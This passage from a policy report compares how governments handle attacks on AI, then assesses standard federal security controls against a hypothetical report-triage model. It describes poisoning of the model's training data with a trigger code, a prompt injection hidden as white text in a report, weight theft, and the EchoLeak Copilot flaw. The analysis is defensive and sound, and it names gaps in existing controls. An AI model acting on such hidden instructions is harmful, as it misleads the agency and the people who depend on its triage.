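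Its opening section sets three aims: to harden government and private computer systems against outside threats, to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and to develop AI-enabled capabilities. The first tasks are in Section 2, which gave the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 30 days to "prioritize" the cyber defence of national security systems, the most sensitive military and intelligence computers. The Pentagon had the same deadline for its own systems. In both cases the order calls for "appropriate and expeditious action" but does not specify what that action should be.

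Under the clause on civilian systems, CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives and guidance to speed up the defence of civilian agencies' systems and expand programmes that offer AI-enabled defensive tools. It also had to help agencies, states and small operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

Section 2 also gave the Treasury 30 days to form, with industry, a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates their repair. OMB had 30 days to determine whether any existing grant programmes had money for developers of AI that detects vulnerabilities. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring, had 60 days to expand the routes into government for cybersecurity specialists.

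Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at cyber operations. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that an unsigned draft had set the period at 90 days.

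Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. People usually call this a bar on licensing, but it only prevents officials from using Section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme. It does not stop Congress from creating one or cancel powers that agencies hold under other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration has also used compulsion, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

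Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or to commit other crimes during a break-in. Section 5 makes the order subject to available appropriations and gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

The order does much better than the strategy on two of the four checks, responsible bodies and due dates, but no better on funding and measures of success. The Congressional Research Service breaks the order down into nine tasks. All nine have a responsible body, and all but the prosecutions have a due date. None comes with new money, and the Treasury had made no specific request for clearinghouse funds in the 2027 budget. No task has a measure of success, so the Pentagon could meet its deadline by sending a memo telling staff to prioritise cyber defence.

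### Whether the order protects AI or protects against it

Judging by its tasks, the order is mainly about defending ordinary computer systems against attackers who use AI, partly by using AI for defence. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) similarly describes it as a light-touch order on cyber risks "stemming from frontier AI". The benchmarking and prosecution clauses deal with AI as a means of attack, while those on defensive products, the clearinghouse and grants deal with it as a defensive tool. The clauses on national security and Pentagon systems do not mention AI.

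One exception is the handover of unreleased models by developers, for which the framework must include protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. This treats the model as an asset that needs protecting, with good reason, since the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. Another exception is the opening section's aim of preventing intellectual property theft, which treats AI companies as victims, but no task in the order is devoted to it.

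National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a companion document on using AI for national security that Trump issued on 5 June, goes further. According to the same Congressional Research Service analysis, it directs the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. It also calls for AI adopted for national security to be reliable, robust and controllable. The administration therefore does recognise AI as a target, but the memorandum is written for national security bodies and gives no equivalent instruction to a civilian agency with a triage system.

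For the triage system, if CISA makes agencies patch faster, an intruder will find it harder to enter a server and copy the model's weights. The clearinghouse might repair a flaw in the code that loads model files, since that is ordinary software. Neither measure addresses a business owner who hides an instruction in a report. The prosecution clause does not fit that person either, because it applies to people who use AI to break into a computer, and the business owner has only used text to mislead an AI. Nor does it fit an engineer at the contractor who copies the weights with one ordinary command. Other laws may cover both people, but the order does not make either a priority.

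### Which tasks were done

Three of the order's tasks left a public trace that an outsider can compare with the deadline.

| Task | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Directives for civilian agencies | 2 July 2026 | CISA issued a directive on 10 June |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | 2 July 2026 | White House announced its launch on 14 July |
| Voluntary framework for frontier models | 1 August 2026 | Official confirmed on 3 August that it was final; still unpublished in mid-October |

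CISA (2026) acted first, issuing a directive eight days after the order that requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them postpone lower-risk ones. CyberScoop reports that the agency did so partly because AI has shortened the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack. The directive addresses the first part of the civilian clause, but it does not complete the separate tasks of expanding defensive programmes and giving rural hospitals access to tools.

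The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, started 12 days late, based on the launch date in K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). This is a small delay for a body that several departments had to set up with industry. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* explains that it works on flaws in ordinary software, helping organisations find them with AI and fix them before attackers exploit them.

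The framework is harder to judge. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that, on the Monday after the Saturday deadline, a White House official confirmed the text was final but gave no details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not released it on 10 September. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that it was still unreleased in mid-October. It was unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a developer that joins can still share its models with foreign governments.

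Conner also calls the voluntary scheme a "de facto" licensing system. A developer that sells to the government may well feel unable to refuse a voluntary request, especially after the compulsory suspension of Anthropic's model. The framework's text would be the best evidence for or against Conner's claim, but while it stays secret neither the critics nor the administration can settle the point.

Some of the other tasks would not have been easy to check even with publication. The benchmarking process is classified by design. OMB only had to determine whether grant money existed, so it could have completed its task by concluding that there was none. A count of finished tasks measures how active the agencies were, but not how much safer their systems became.

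### Who is left to carry it out

CISA, which has a part in most of the order's cyber tasks, has become much smaller. Fattahi reports that it lost roughly 1,000 staff between early 2025 and March 2026, and that the administration's 2026 budget proposed cutting its workforce from about 3,700 positions to 2,600. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, puts the reduction at a third. It adds that the agency has had no Senate-confirmed head since Trump took office and that the latest budget proposal would cut another $700 million.

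The losses affect working relationships as well as headcount. An industry source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) complained that companies found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Two other sources told Axios that CISA had played a secondary role in the response to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and similar models. One anonymous complaint is weak evidence, and CISA did issue its directive more than three weeks early. But the agency has revised rules on software patches for years, while writing requirements to address attacks on machine-learning models would need specialists that a shrinking agency may struggle to keep.

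The White House cannot easily do the work itself. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order, but it has only a few dozen staff, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

The administration also added a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead...* (2026) lists among its members the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury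 Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

Geller (2026) writes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. The task force has some security expertise, since Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and Bessent's department runs Gold Eagle, but the missing agency is the one that can order civilian agencies to fix their systems. If the task force decides that agencies should test their language models for prompt injection, it will need CISA or OMB to make this a requirement.

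The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends about 12 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Theft of a model or hidden instructions could come under the first or third heading, but the headings don't require the advisers to examine either.

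### The administration's case for short direction

Officials described the strategy's brevity as deliberate, according to Fattahi, and promised a detailed plan to follow. They argue against longer documents in the strategy itself, warning that cyber defence should not become a "costly checklist" that delays action. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston similarly defended the June order, in a statement quoted by IAPP, as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". Vance repeated the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them when the White House presented a further executive order and a voluntary industry accord on 29 September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

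Events since March give this argument some support. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April because of its hacking ability, a month after the strategy came out. A long strategy with detailed objectives would not have covered that and might have tied agencies to the wrong objectives. The administration instead wrote an order in June, and CISA issued a directive the following week. Knowledge of attacks on machine-learning models also changes quickly, so a technique named in a strategy could be out of date before an agency wrote it into a contract.

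But the June order also weakens the argument. It is shorter than the strategy and still names bodies and dates, so brevity does not explain why the strategy names none. Flexible direction depends on someone filling in the details later, and officials did so within weeks for flaws in ordinary software. The national security memorandum partly follows up on the promise to secure the AI technology stack, but the June order gave civilian agencies that run machine-learning systems no comparable task.

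### GAO's four questions

GAO, Congress's auditor, took much the same approach in its November 2026 assessment, which set out to answer four questions: how AI has strengthened attackers, how defenders use it, what difficulties they have in using it, and what policymakers could do. Under the reading method, AI is the weapon in the first question and the tool in the next two. None of the four covers attacks on the machine-learning systems that agencies run.

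This choice of scope is reasonable for a study of AI in cyberattack and defence. GAO still touches on AI as a target when it warns that generative AI introduces new risks that can enlarge the attack surface, the number of places where an attacker can try to get in. It also found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence, which may help explain why officials write so few measures of success into their orders.

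Several of the 16 policy options in the assessment would suit the triage system if agencies applied them beyond cybersecurity products. One is to validate an AI tool's output before and during deployment. Another is to keep a fallback, such as fixed rules or a manual procedure, for when the AI fails. Officials could read a random sample of the 9,800 reports the triage system marks routine each day, and staff could pick out urgent reports by hand if the sample showed that someone had been manipulating the model. GAO does not require agencies to adopt any of these options.

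## Comparing how other governments treat attacks on AI

Other governments face the same attacks on machine-learning systems as the United States, but their responses differ in which attackers they name, whether they treat AI as a target, whom their rules bind, and whether those rules cover defence. The European Union has the strongest law, which requires some developers to make their systems resist attacks it names, but it exempts military systems and its main duty does not apply yet. The United Kingdom has a more detailed code, but it is voluntary.

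### Two British cyber plans

The British government published two cyber plans in 2026, one for its own systems and one for the whole economy. The first, the *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), came out in January. In it, ministers admit that they cannot meet their target of making every government organisation resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. They estimate that 28% of government technology is obsolete and therefore highly vulnerable.

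The plan describes the attackers as hostile states and organised criminals. It names one ransomware gang, Rhysida, which attacked the British Library in 2023, but no hostile country. Officials have to look for those names in the annual reviews of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which discuss China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The plan mentions generative AI mainly as an example of a new technology whose widespread adoption creates risks too large for one organisation to manage. The government does not break those risks down into particular attacks, such as data poisoning or prompt injection.

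The plan is much easier to check than the US strategy. A new Government Cyber Unit, backed by more than £210 million, sets mandatory policy, and the most senior official in each organisation is personally accountable for its cyber risk. Many of the targets are percentages: by April 2029, for example, 80% of departments should have written a standard security profile for at least two of their most common technology platforms. The government also wants 80% of new contracts with managed or digital service providers to contain security schedules, but only in a final phase that starts in April 2029 and has no end date.

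If a British department ran the triage system, its head would be accountable for any theft of the model's weights by an engineer, because the plan treats insider threats as a risk for each organisation. The Government Cyber Unit would manage the risks of attacks by foreign states and of adopting generative AI across government. The risk that a business owner hides an instruction in a report could fall into either category, and neither requires anyone to test whether the model would follow it.

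The second plan, the Cabinet Office's *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026), followed on 9 December. According to Martin's *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (2026), it began as a national cyber strategy due by the end of 2025, but officials renamed it and postponed it several times. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of "national reckoning"* (2026), warns of "state-backed and AI-enabled threats". It promises a centre in Manchester to develop expertise on AI-driven threats and £60 million for a national Cyber Shield that uses AI for defence. These measures treat AI as a weapon or a tool, and none of the measures in the announcement is about protecting a model from attack.

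In remarks prepared for the launch, Security Minister Dan Jarvis argued that AI is exposing old vulnerabilities that better AI guardrails alone would not fix. His argument holds for ordinary networks, but the triage system's worst weakness is in its model.

The version of the plan that Martin saw, described in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*, creates no new legal obligations apart from its measures on ransomware. Public-sector suppliers will need Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security measures such as firewalls, software updates and access control, or an equivalent. Some government contracts have required Cyber Essentials since 2014, and the triage contractor could hold the certificate without having tested its model. A bill before Parliament may do more because it would regulate data centres and some managed service providers for the first time. In October,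 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) added that the government would consider using the same regime for AI incidents and for AI systems that evade human oversight.

The December plan covers defence under a commitment to "prepare for warfighting", which includes automated detection and response to protect military systems. Martin points out that ministers had already committed the attached £2.5 billion in June. The Ministry of Defence's own 2024 directive on dependable AI builds on a principle that military AI must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

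### The British code and the ETSI standard

The British government had dealt with attacks on AI directly a year earlier, in the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). It argued that AI needs a separate code because it differs from other software, and gave data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among its reasons. The code has 13 principles, which ask organisations to:

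1. train staff to recognise threats to AI, according to their roles
2. design the system to withstand attacks, and limit its permissions on other systems
3. analyse threats such as data poisoning, and warn users about those that developers cannot resolve
4. make human oversight possible, with outputs that people can assess
5. keep an inventory of models, data and other assets, protect them, and be able to restore a known good version
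6. secure the infrastructure, for example by limiting how fast outsiders can query a model
7. check suppliers, and justify in writing any use of a poorly documented model
8. document data, models and prompts, including where public training data came from
9. test the system before release and again before deployment, preferably with independent testers
10. keep users and other affected people informed
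11. provide security updates
12. monitor how the system behaves
13. dispose of data and models properly

The limit on permissions is probably the most useful of these for the triage system, because it keeps a manipulated model away from tools such as a mailbox. The code also advises developers to record the address and collection date of every web page they gather, so that if somebody later reports a poisoned page, they can check whether they trained on it. This does not prevent poisoning, and the code acknowledges that developers are likely to discover it only after training, if at all.

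No one can currently meet the requirement that developers and operators "shall ensure" their systems withstand adversarial attacks. In a later post for the NCSC, David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Another provision is more realistic and warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

The code divides the work between developers, who create or adapt a model, and system operators, who deploy it. Developers should share their test findings with operators, who then do their own testing. The triage contractor fine-tuned the model and also hosts it, so it would fill both roles and do both rounds of testing. An agency using such a contractor has more reason than most to insist on independent testers, which the code only recommends.

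From the start, the UK government meant the code to become an international standard. It consulted on a draft with 12 principles in the summer of 2024 and received 123 responses. *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, published by the UK's technology department (DSIT), reports that 80% of respondents supported the plan and between 83% and 90% supported each principle. People who respond to a consultation on AI security probably already care about the subject, so these figures are weak evidence of how many companies will comply.

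The department then took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). In April 2025 ETSI (2025) published a technical specification, TS 104 223, which expands the 13 principles into 72 trackable principles. A revised version, EN 304 223, became a European Standard after national standards bodies voted to approve it. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that ETSI released the text in December 2025. ETSI announced it on 15 January 2026.

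Despite its new status, the standard is still voluntary. The catalogue entry from Estonia's standards body, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations, so a company that follows the standard is not automatically presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. The standard is more useful to buyers, because an agency can cite the standard by number in a contract and ask for evidence on each of the 72 points, which would be difficult with general advice.

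### The European Union's duty to resist attacks

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Under Article 15, developers must, where appropriate, have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and confidentiality attacks, which try to extract secrets such as memorised training records. The article does not mention prompt injection by name, but it probably covers white text that makes the triage system misfile a report, since that text is an input designed to cause a mistake.

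Article 15 applies only to "high-risk" systems. The act lists the uses that qualify, including classifying emergency calls and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The triage system would qualify if the agency's reports were emergency calls. If they were complaints about restaurant hygiene, it probably would not, and Article 15 would then not apply even if someone had a strong motive to manipulate the system. The words "where appropriate" also leave developers some room to decide which defences a risk justifies.

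Article 55 separately requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them against adversarial attacks and to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure, including against theft of the weights. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers show that they comply. Developers who follow it specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. These measures do little for the triage system, because anyone can download its base model.

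The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Article 15, the most specific legal duty to resist attacks on AI, was due to apply to most high-risk systems from the same day in 2026. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duty to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

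Article 2 of the act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. The reasons given in the act are that national security is the responsibility of each member state and that international law is a better framework for military AI. Because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, a contractor that sells the same triage system to a navy and to a civilian emergency service would have to meet Article 15 for the civilian version. It might then supply the same safeguards to the navy, but the act would not require it to.

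Two broader EU laws fill some of the gaps. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software to design their products securely and fix vulnerabilities. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, and a high-risk AI product that meets them also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. But the law covers products that customers buy, and the triage system is a service on the contractor's own servers, so the law may not apply to it.

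The NIS2 directive is a better fit because it requires cloud providers, managed service providers and central government bodies to manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers. However, it sets no specific requirements for machine-learning models, and its general duties would protect the file of weights better than the model's decisions about which reports are urgent. Both laws have exclusions for defence and national security.

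### China's law and its voluntary framework

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, training data and computing power, and to strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. It also encourages the use of AI in managing cybersecurity. The law is binding and carries fines of up to 10 million yuan (roughly $1.4 million) for the most serious violations, but the AI article mostly describes what the state will do and does not specify which attacks the operator of a model must prevent.

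China's cybersecurity standards committee published its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The framework includes adversarial attacks, poisoned training data, and model theft and tampering in its list of risks, and matches risks with technical countermeasures. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the framework puts these attacks alongside harmful content, accidents and loss of control over AI. The framework is voluntary. China's binding rules on generative AI apply to services for the public, so they would not cover a model that an agency uses only internally.

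Neither document names a foreign attacker, though Chinese authorities do so elsewhere. In October 2025, for instance, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time. Military networks are outside the ordinary rules because the Cybersecurity Law leaves their protection to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Outsiders can therefore learn much less about how China protects military AI than about what it asks of companies.

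### Specific measures in Australia and Japan

Australia goes into more technical detail than most governments. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, publishes an Information Security Manual that federal agencies, including the defence department, apply under the government's protective security policy. One of its controls for applications built on language models calls for measuring the perplexity of each prompt, meaning how improbable the text is according to a model, to catch strings of odd characters that attackers append to get past safeguards.

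An auditor can more easily check whether a contractor has such a filter than whether it has kept a promise to make AI secure. But the control is limited by the technique it describes, because a report to the triage system that contains a fluent sentence such as "this matter has been resolved and is routine" would look probable. The manual also calls for developers to address a widely used list of the ten main risks to language-model applications. That list includes prompt injection and is easier to keep up to date.

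Japan is more direct about its attackers, naming China, Russia and North Korea in its cybersecurity strategy of December 2025, as it did in 2021. The new strategy also treats securing AI as a separate task from using AI for security. Like a strategy in the United States, it does not bind contractors. A law that Japan passed in May 2025 allows the police and the armed forces to disable servers used in serious attacks. This could help against a foreign intelligence service, but not when someone has typed a misleading sentence into a report, because there is no server to disable.

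### NATO and military AI

The exclusions in EU law leave military AI to national governments, but NATO gives its members a common position. In its 2021 AI strategy, the alliance warned that state and non-state actors would probably try to exploit flaws in allied AI. Members agreed to try to protect it from interference, manipulation and sabotage. They also supported security certification for AI, including threat analysis and audits that stress-test systems. The strategy's six principles of responsible use include reliability, and NATO kept all six when it revised the strategy in 2024.

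NATO treats military AI as a target for attackers more clearly than most national cyber strategies do. But NATO's commitments are political, and each member has to carry them out through its own rules and contracts. A supplier to two allied armies could therefore face two different sets of tests for the same model, or no AI-specific test from either.

### Joint advice from the cyber agencies

Cyber agencies from several countries have also written joint guidance. The UK and the United States led work on the first major document, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, published in November 2023. According to the UK government, 19 international partners endorsed it. The guidelines cover four stages of a system's life. During design, staff should learn about the threats, work out how someone might attack their system, and consider security when they choose a model. During development,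 they should check suppliers, protect models and data, and document both. Before deployment, they should secure the infrastructure, prepare for incidents and test the system. Once it is running, they should monitor its inputs and outputs, manage updates and share what they learn. The British code recommends much the same practices and also covers disposal.

*AI Data Security*, which agencies from the United States, the UK, Australia and New Zealand published in May 2025, focuses on the data a model learns from. It advises organisations to track where data came from, use digital signatures and checksums to detect changes, and encrypt and securely delete data. These measures would help detect changes made to the triage system's 50,000 records after officials had approved them, but would miss a trigger code that an outsider had planted in harmless reports, because a signature only confirms that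 nobody has changed the reports since officials labelled them.

In December 2025 a larger group, which also included Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, published advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps and power stations. The agencies advised operators to decide first whether they need AI at all, then to keep people responsible for safety and make sure the plant can run without AI. They stressed that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these settings. They also preferred that operators send data out of the control network for analysis rather than give an AI system permanent access to the network, so that an attacker who manipulated the model would have no direct route to the equipment.

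*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), from the agencies of the United States, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, applies the same caution to AI agents. It recommends starting with low-risk tasks and giving an agent only the access it needs. If the agency wanted the triage system to send alerts by itself, it could first have the model draft them for an official to approve.

All this is advice, and the British experience gives some reason to doubt that advice is enough. When the UK launched a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge in July 2026, fewer than 15 of the FTSE 350 companies signed, according to Martin, although ministers had written to each of them. A company can have good security without signing a pledge, but the first year of official assessments of government departments found widespread weakness in basics such as tracking assets and monitoring systems, even though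 the government had had a cyber strategy for the public sector since 2022.

Advice can be issued faster than law. The agencies went from general guidance to separate documents on data, industrial systems and agents in about two and a half years, while Article 15 will first apply more than three years after its adoption. A legal duty also achieves little if nobody can say how to test for compliance, which was part of the Commission's reason for the delay. The agency with the triage system does not have to wait for the law or for a way to test compliance, because it can make the advice binding on its own contractor by writing it into the contract. A contract cannot bind a developer that publishes its weights and has no agreement with the agency, so a law like the AI Act has a clear advantage there.

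### The four points compared

| Government or body | Attackers named | AI as a target | Who is bound | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Hostile states and criminals in general; no hostile country in the January 2026 plan | Detailed in the voluntary code; a minor subject in the January plan | Departments, by mandatory cyber policy; suppliers, through contracts; nobody, by the AI code | Military cyber programme in the December plan; separate directive on military AI |
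| European Union | None in the AI Act | Article 15 lists attacks; Article 55 protects the largest models | Developers of the largest models now; developers of high-risk systems from December 2027 | Excluded where the purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security |
| China | None in the law or framework | Attacks listed in the framework; general supervision in the law | Network operators, by the law; nobody, by the framework | Separate rules from the Central Military Commission |
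| Australia | None in the security manual | Specific controls for language-model applications | Federal agencies | Defence department included |
| Japan | China, Russia and North Korea | A separate task in the strategy | Nobody directly, by the strategy | Armed forces may help disable attackers' servers |
| NATO | State and non-state actors in general | Warns of interference, manipulation and sabotage | Members, by political commitment | Main subject of its AI strategy |
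| United States | No country named as an attacker in the 2026 strategy | Two broad promises in the strategy | Nobody directly, by the strategy | Separate law requires a Pentagon policy on AI security |

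## Choosing controls for systems that agencies run

A US agency that wants to protect a machine-learning system can start from rules it already has to follow. Federal policy requires every civilian agency to follow the same steps for any computer system, including one that uses machine learning: list it, rate the harm if it fails, select controls, authorise it and monitor it. But the standard controls protect the servers a model runs on far better than they protect the model's decisions, and NIST has not finished the guidance that should correct this.

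### From inventory to monitoring

Two rules require the agency to list the triage system in separate inventories. FISMA, the federal information-security law, requires an inventory of major information systems, meaning sets of computers, software and data. OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires a yearly inventory of AI use cases, meaning purposes such as sorting reports. The agency's AI office can therefore publish a complete list of use cases even if its security office does not know about one of the systems used for them.

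Some AI is also hard to notice. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* that AI increasingly comes embedded in existing products, especially bought ones, which makes an inventory harder to keep current. A useful entry for the triage system would identify not only the server but also the base model and its source, the current version of the fine-tuned weights, the 50,000 training records, the instructions the agency gives the model, and any connected tools, since an attacker might target any of these.

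Next, the agency uses a federal standard called FIPS 199 to rate the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could cause. It rates each of the three separately as low, moderate or high. Moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm, such as loss of life. The highest of the three ratings sets the level for the whole system.

Suppose the agency rates confidentiality as moderate because the training records contain personal details. It also rates integrity as moderate because officials eventually read every report, even if manipulation delays some. It rates availability as low because officials could read reports in order of arrival for a few days without the system. The triage system as a whole is then rated moderate. If a delay of a few hours could lead to a death, integrity would be rated high, and so would the whole system.

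Megas and colleagues advise that a model is generally as sensitive as the data it learned from and the data it can access in use, so the weights file should get at least the same sensitivity rating as the records in the database. It is easy to forget this step once the database has been rated.

OMB's memorandum classes a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency must then test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and ensure that people can oversee it. The memorandum calls for tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, but an agency could probably meet that requirement by testing the system on ordinary reports that nobody has tampered with.

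The agency then selects controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, which contains more than 1,000 controls and enhancements (stricter or more specific additions to a control) in 20 families. A companion volume groups them into a baseline for each level of harm, and the moderate baseline has 287. Another federal standard, FIPS 200, requires agencies to start from the right baseline. They may tailor it by adding, dropping or adjusting controls if they record their reasons. Because the contractor runs the triage system on the agency's behalf, SP 800-53 applies rather than the shorter SP 800-171, which protects government information on contractors' own systems.

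OMB's Circular A-130 requires a senior official to authorise the system before it goes into use. The official reads the assessment, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if so, signs an authorisation to operate. Cloud services also go through FedRAMP, a government programme in which one security review can serve many agencies. OMB's guidance for FedRAMP excludes systems that serve a single agency and are not a shared service, so a custom triage system probably needs only the agency's own authorisation. If the contractor rented its servers from a FedRAMP-authorised provider, the agency could reuse the provider's evidence about buildings, networks and machines, but that evidence would not cover how the fine-tuned model treats white text.

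Circular A-130 requires agencies to keep checking their controls for as long as a system runs, and FISMA requires an independent evaluation of each agency's security every year. These rules suit a model whose behaviour can change, but an agency mostly monitors what its controls measure, so its choice of controls largely determines what it notices.

### Six controls against three attacks

The comparison below uses three attacks on the triage system: an outsider submits harmless reports that plant a trigger code in the training records, a business owner writes an instruction in white text, and an engineer or intruder copies the weights file.

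**Access limits.** Least privilege (AC-06) gives each person and program only the access needed for its work. Of the six controls, it is the best against copied weights because the contractor can restrict the file to a few accounts, though an engineer who needs the file can still copy it. It also prevents outsiders from changing labels in the training set, but they can still send in reports, which is how the poisoned record arrives. It only reduces the damage from the injected instruction, by keeping the model from using tools such as a mailbox.

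**Flaw repair.** Control SI-02 requires the agency to find flaws, test the corrections and install them within a set time. This fixes flaws that an intruder could use to reach the weights. The poisoned record can't be patched in this way, and the contractor would have to work out which of 50,000 records to remove and then retrain the model. Vendors do sometimes repair products against injected instructions. In 2025, for example, Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw that let text hidden in an email make its Copilot assistant leak a user's data. Such a repair can block one way for data to leave the system without making the model any more resistant to injected instructions.

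A vulnerability scanner run under control RA-05 compares software versions and settings with a database of known flaws. It might find an outdated library on the contractor's server that would let someone in to copy the weights. It does not read the 50,000 records or send the model a report with hidden text, so it would miss the other two attacks and could still report no problems.

**File integrity.** To meet control SI-07, the contractor typically computes a digital fingerprint of each important file and later checks whether the file still matches it. Like the signatures that the joint advice on AI data recommends, this check would detect swapped weights or edits to approved records, but would miss a trigger code planted before the fingerprint was computed. It would also miss the white text in the report, which arrives exactly as its sender wrote it, and the copying of a file, which does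 not change the file.

**Logging.** Controls AU-02 and AU-06 cover what the system records and who reviews it. A log that shows who opened the weights file and how much data left the server is good evidence of theft, though often only after the theft has happened. Logs can also help with the other two attacks if they record the right details. Megas and colleagues want agencies to log details such as detection thresholds and the settings a model runs with. The triage contractor should also store the text as the model received it, because white text that is invisible on the page shows up in the extracted text. At 10,000 reports a day, the contractor would store 3.65 million a year, so reviewers need to know what to search for.

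**Supply-chain checks.** The SR family covers suppliers and the origin of components, which gives the agency a reason to ask where the base model came from and how the contractor vets its engineers. Members of the public who send in reports are not suppliers, so these checks would not normally apply to the poisoned record or the white text. The control on documenting provenance (SR-04) would help trace training records to their source, but none of the standard baselines includes it.

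| Control | Poisoned record | Injected instruction | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Partial: protects labels, but outsiders can still submit reports | Limits the damage, not the attack | Strong, except against staff who need the file |
| Flaw repair | None: the contractor must retrain | Can close some routes for stolen data | Good: closes holes in the server |
| Vulnerability scanning | None | None | Good: finds known holes in the server |
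| File integrity | Detects later changes only | None | None: copying changes nothing |
| Logging | Helps trace the record afterwards | Helps if the log keeps the full text | Good for detection, often too late to prevent it |
| Supply-chain checks | Covers the base model, not the public's reports | None | Partial: vetting of contractor and staff |

The column for copied weights shows the strongest protection because weights are stored in a file, and controls that protect other files also protect that one. An agency could apply all six controls properly and still be unable to stop a business owner's hidden sentence from moving a report down the queue.

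### Why repair and scanning transfer worst

Access limits and logs deal with people, accounts and files, so they apply to machine-learning systems too. Repair and scanning deal with code defects that can be listed by version number and patched, but a weakness the model has learned cannot be listed or patched this way. No version of the triage model is known to be free of prompt injection, so a scanner has nothing to compare it with.

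Going back to an older version may not help either. Megas and colleagues warn that if earlier models have the same weakness, building and deploying a resistant one may be difficult. Yet in their ratings for securing AI, where 1 is the highest priority, they give software maintenance a 3 and comment that standard practices apply. That is reasonable for the software around the model, but standard maintenance practices offer an agency little help with the model itself.

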